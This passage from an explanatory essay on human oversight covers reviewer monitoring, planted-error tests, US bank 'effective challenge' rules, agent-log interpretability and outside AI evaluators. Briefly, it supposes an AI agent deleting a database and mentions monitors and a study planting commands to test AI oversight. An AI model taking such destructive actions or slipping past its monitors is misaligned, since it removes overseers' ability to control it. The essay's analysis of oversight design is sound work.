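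They also suggest "guardian agents" that would watch the interaction and alert someone when oversight seems to be weakening. A guardian agent is another automated fix, with its own threshold, misses and false alarms, and the erosion argument applies to it as much as to any other monitor.

### Surveillance and gaming

Measuring how well people review requires monitoring them at work. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. They also cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. Reviewers can leave a window open while away from their desks if their employer tracks review times, or reject a few harmless requests each day if it tracks disagreement. Either tactic would improve the figures without improving the review.

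Planted errors are harder to game because the reviewer has to find something. But reviewers who know their pay or job depends on the score have a strong reason to learn what planted errors look like. EU rules already require extra training for airport screeners whose scores on such tests fall below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

Airports also run covert tests, and Buser and colleagues don't think planted images can replace them. A screener who presses the button and learns that there is no planted image may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Covert tests remind people that a threat can be real, and they also cover hand searches, which planted images don't.

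Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these dangers against the benefits. One possibility is to report results only for teams, which needs fewer planted errors per person and gives individuals less to fear. However, it won't identify a reviewer who misses nearly everything.

### Effective challenge in American banks

All these measures concern people who review a system's output. American bank regulators also want people to question the system itself, a practice they call "effective challenge". In bank regulation, a model is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates. JPMorgan's model of how much its portfolio could lose is one example.

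The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. It defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life, from development to monitoring in use. The challengers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence within the bank to get the model changed. The 2011 guidance it replaced similarly listed "incentives, competence, and influence".

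Effective challenge differs from a second opinion because it requires influence. This requirement addresses the gap in authority, which planted errors and practice do not. Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models could fail together because they rely on the same assumptions, data or methods, which is the problem of correlated checks. But challenging a model takes a lot of time from scarce experts, and it won't catch an individual mistake, such as a trader typing a number into the wrong box.

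Guidance also does not guarantee that anyone will follow the principle. The 2011 version was already in place when JPMorgan adopted its faulty risk model. The current version is weaker in one respect, because under it regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes simple rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it may not cover some fixed thresholds.

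The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. Banks are supposed to work out suitable controls themselves. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out the hardest questions alone. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), promised a request for information on banks' use of AI. In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence", but according to Newsroom America the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

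### Reviewers, designers or outside assessors

An organisation with limited money has to decide whether to spend it on the people who review individual decisions, on designing and auditing the system, or on giving outsiders access.

The best argument for strengthening individual reviewers is that some faults have to be stopped as they happen. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents are built to handle tasks nobody has spelled out, so before release, testers can't list every way the agents might fail. If an agent deletes a database, an audit the next morning is too late to stop it. The person who gave the agent its task also knows what they meant by it, which no designer or auditor does.

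Passi and Singh agree that people remain necessary, and Samir Passi is an author of both papers, so the papers differ in emphasis. Passi and Singh argue that intervening depends on knowing what the system can do, seeing what it is doing, and having control over it. Developers of the agents they studied had concentrated on ways to intervene, such as approval prompts, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, and asking that person to try harder mainly makes them the one to blame if something goes wrong.

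Passi and Singh want developers to let users click on any part of a result and see the steps behind it. They say organisations that use agents should secure access to logs and independent review before anything goes wrong, and should name who can halt an agent or withdraw its access to other systems.

A second example from their fieldwork shows how useful a well-chosen display can be. An agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. One of the researchers first looked at a simple graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite phase. If they didn't, something had gone wrong before the agent labelled anything. This check takes seconds and relies on knowledge of how flies walk, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. However, two programming languages that number video frames differently could shift every label by one frame,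 and the graph would still look right.

The fieldwork comes from a laboratory whose purpose was to evaluate agents, and it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It also suggests that design can't replace skilled people, since the graph helps only someone who knows how a fly walks.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are often unable to do the job these policies give them. A nominal human check can then make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposed institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. The agency would bear the burden of proof, as manufacturers did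 with the European aviation regulator when they proposed flying with one pilot awake. But the evidence would be gathered before adoption, and people's attention and skill may decline later, so the agency would have to repeat its tests.

Both kinds of institutional oversight can fail if the institution doesn't want to know, as when U.S. Bank stopped testing below its thresholds. Outside assessors are one response. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within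 an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors have more organisational independence than any employee, and they can see evidence that other outsiders can't. But they are too few to review individual actions, and an agreed scope may leave out something nobody at the company has thought to question. If their influence comes mainly from publication, redactions and delays could also weaken it a great deal.

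Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, a useful but not entirely reassuring comparison. Bank examiners have legal powers, yet U.S. Bank hid its alert caps from them, and they overlooked warning signs in what JPMorgan reported. Access helps only if assessors know what to ask for and have time to read what they receive.

Outside assessors could start with tests that are hard to trust when a company runs them on itself, such as Anthropic's study with planted commands. They could choose the commands, plant them in the work of people who know the project, and publish how many commands the people and the classifier each caught and how much sound work each blocked.
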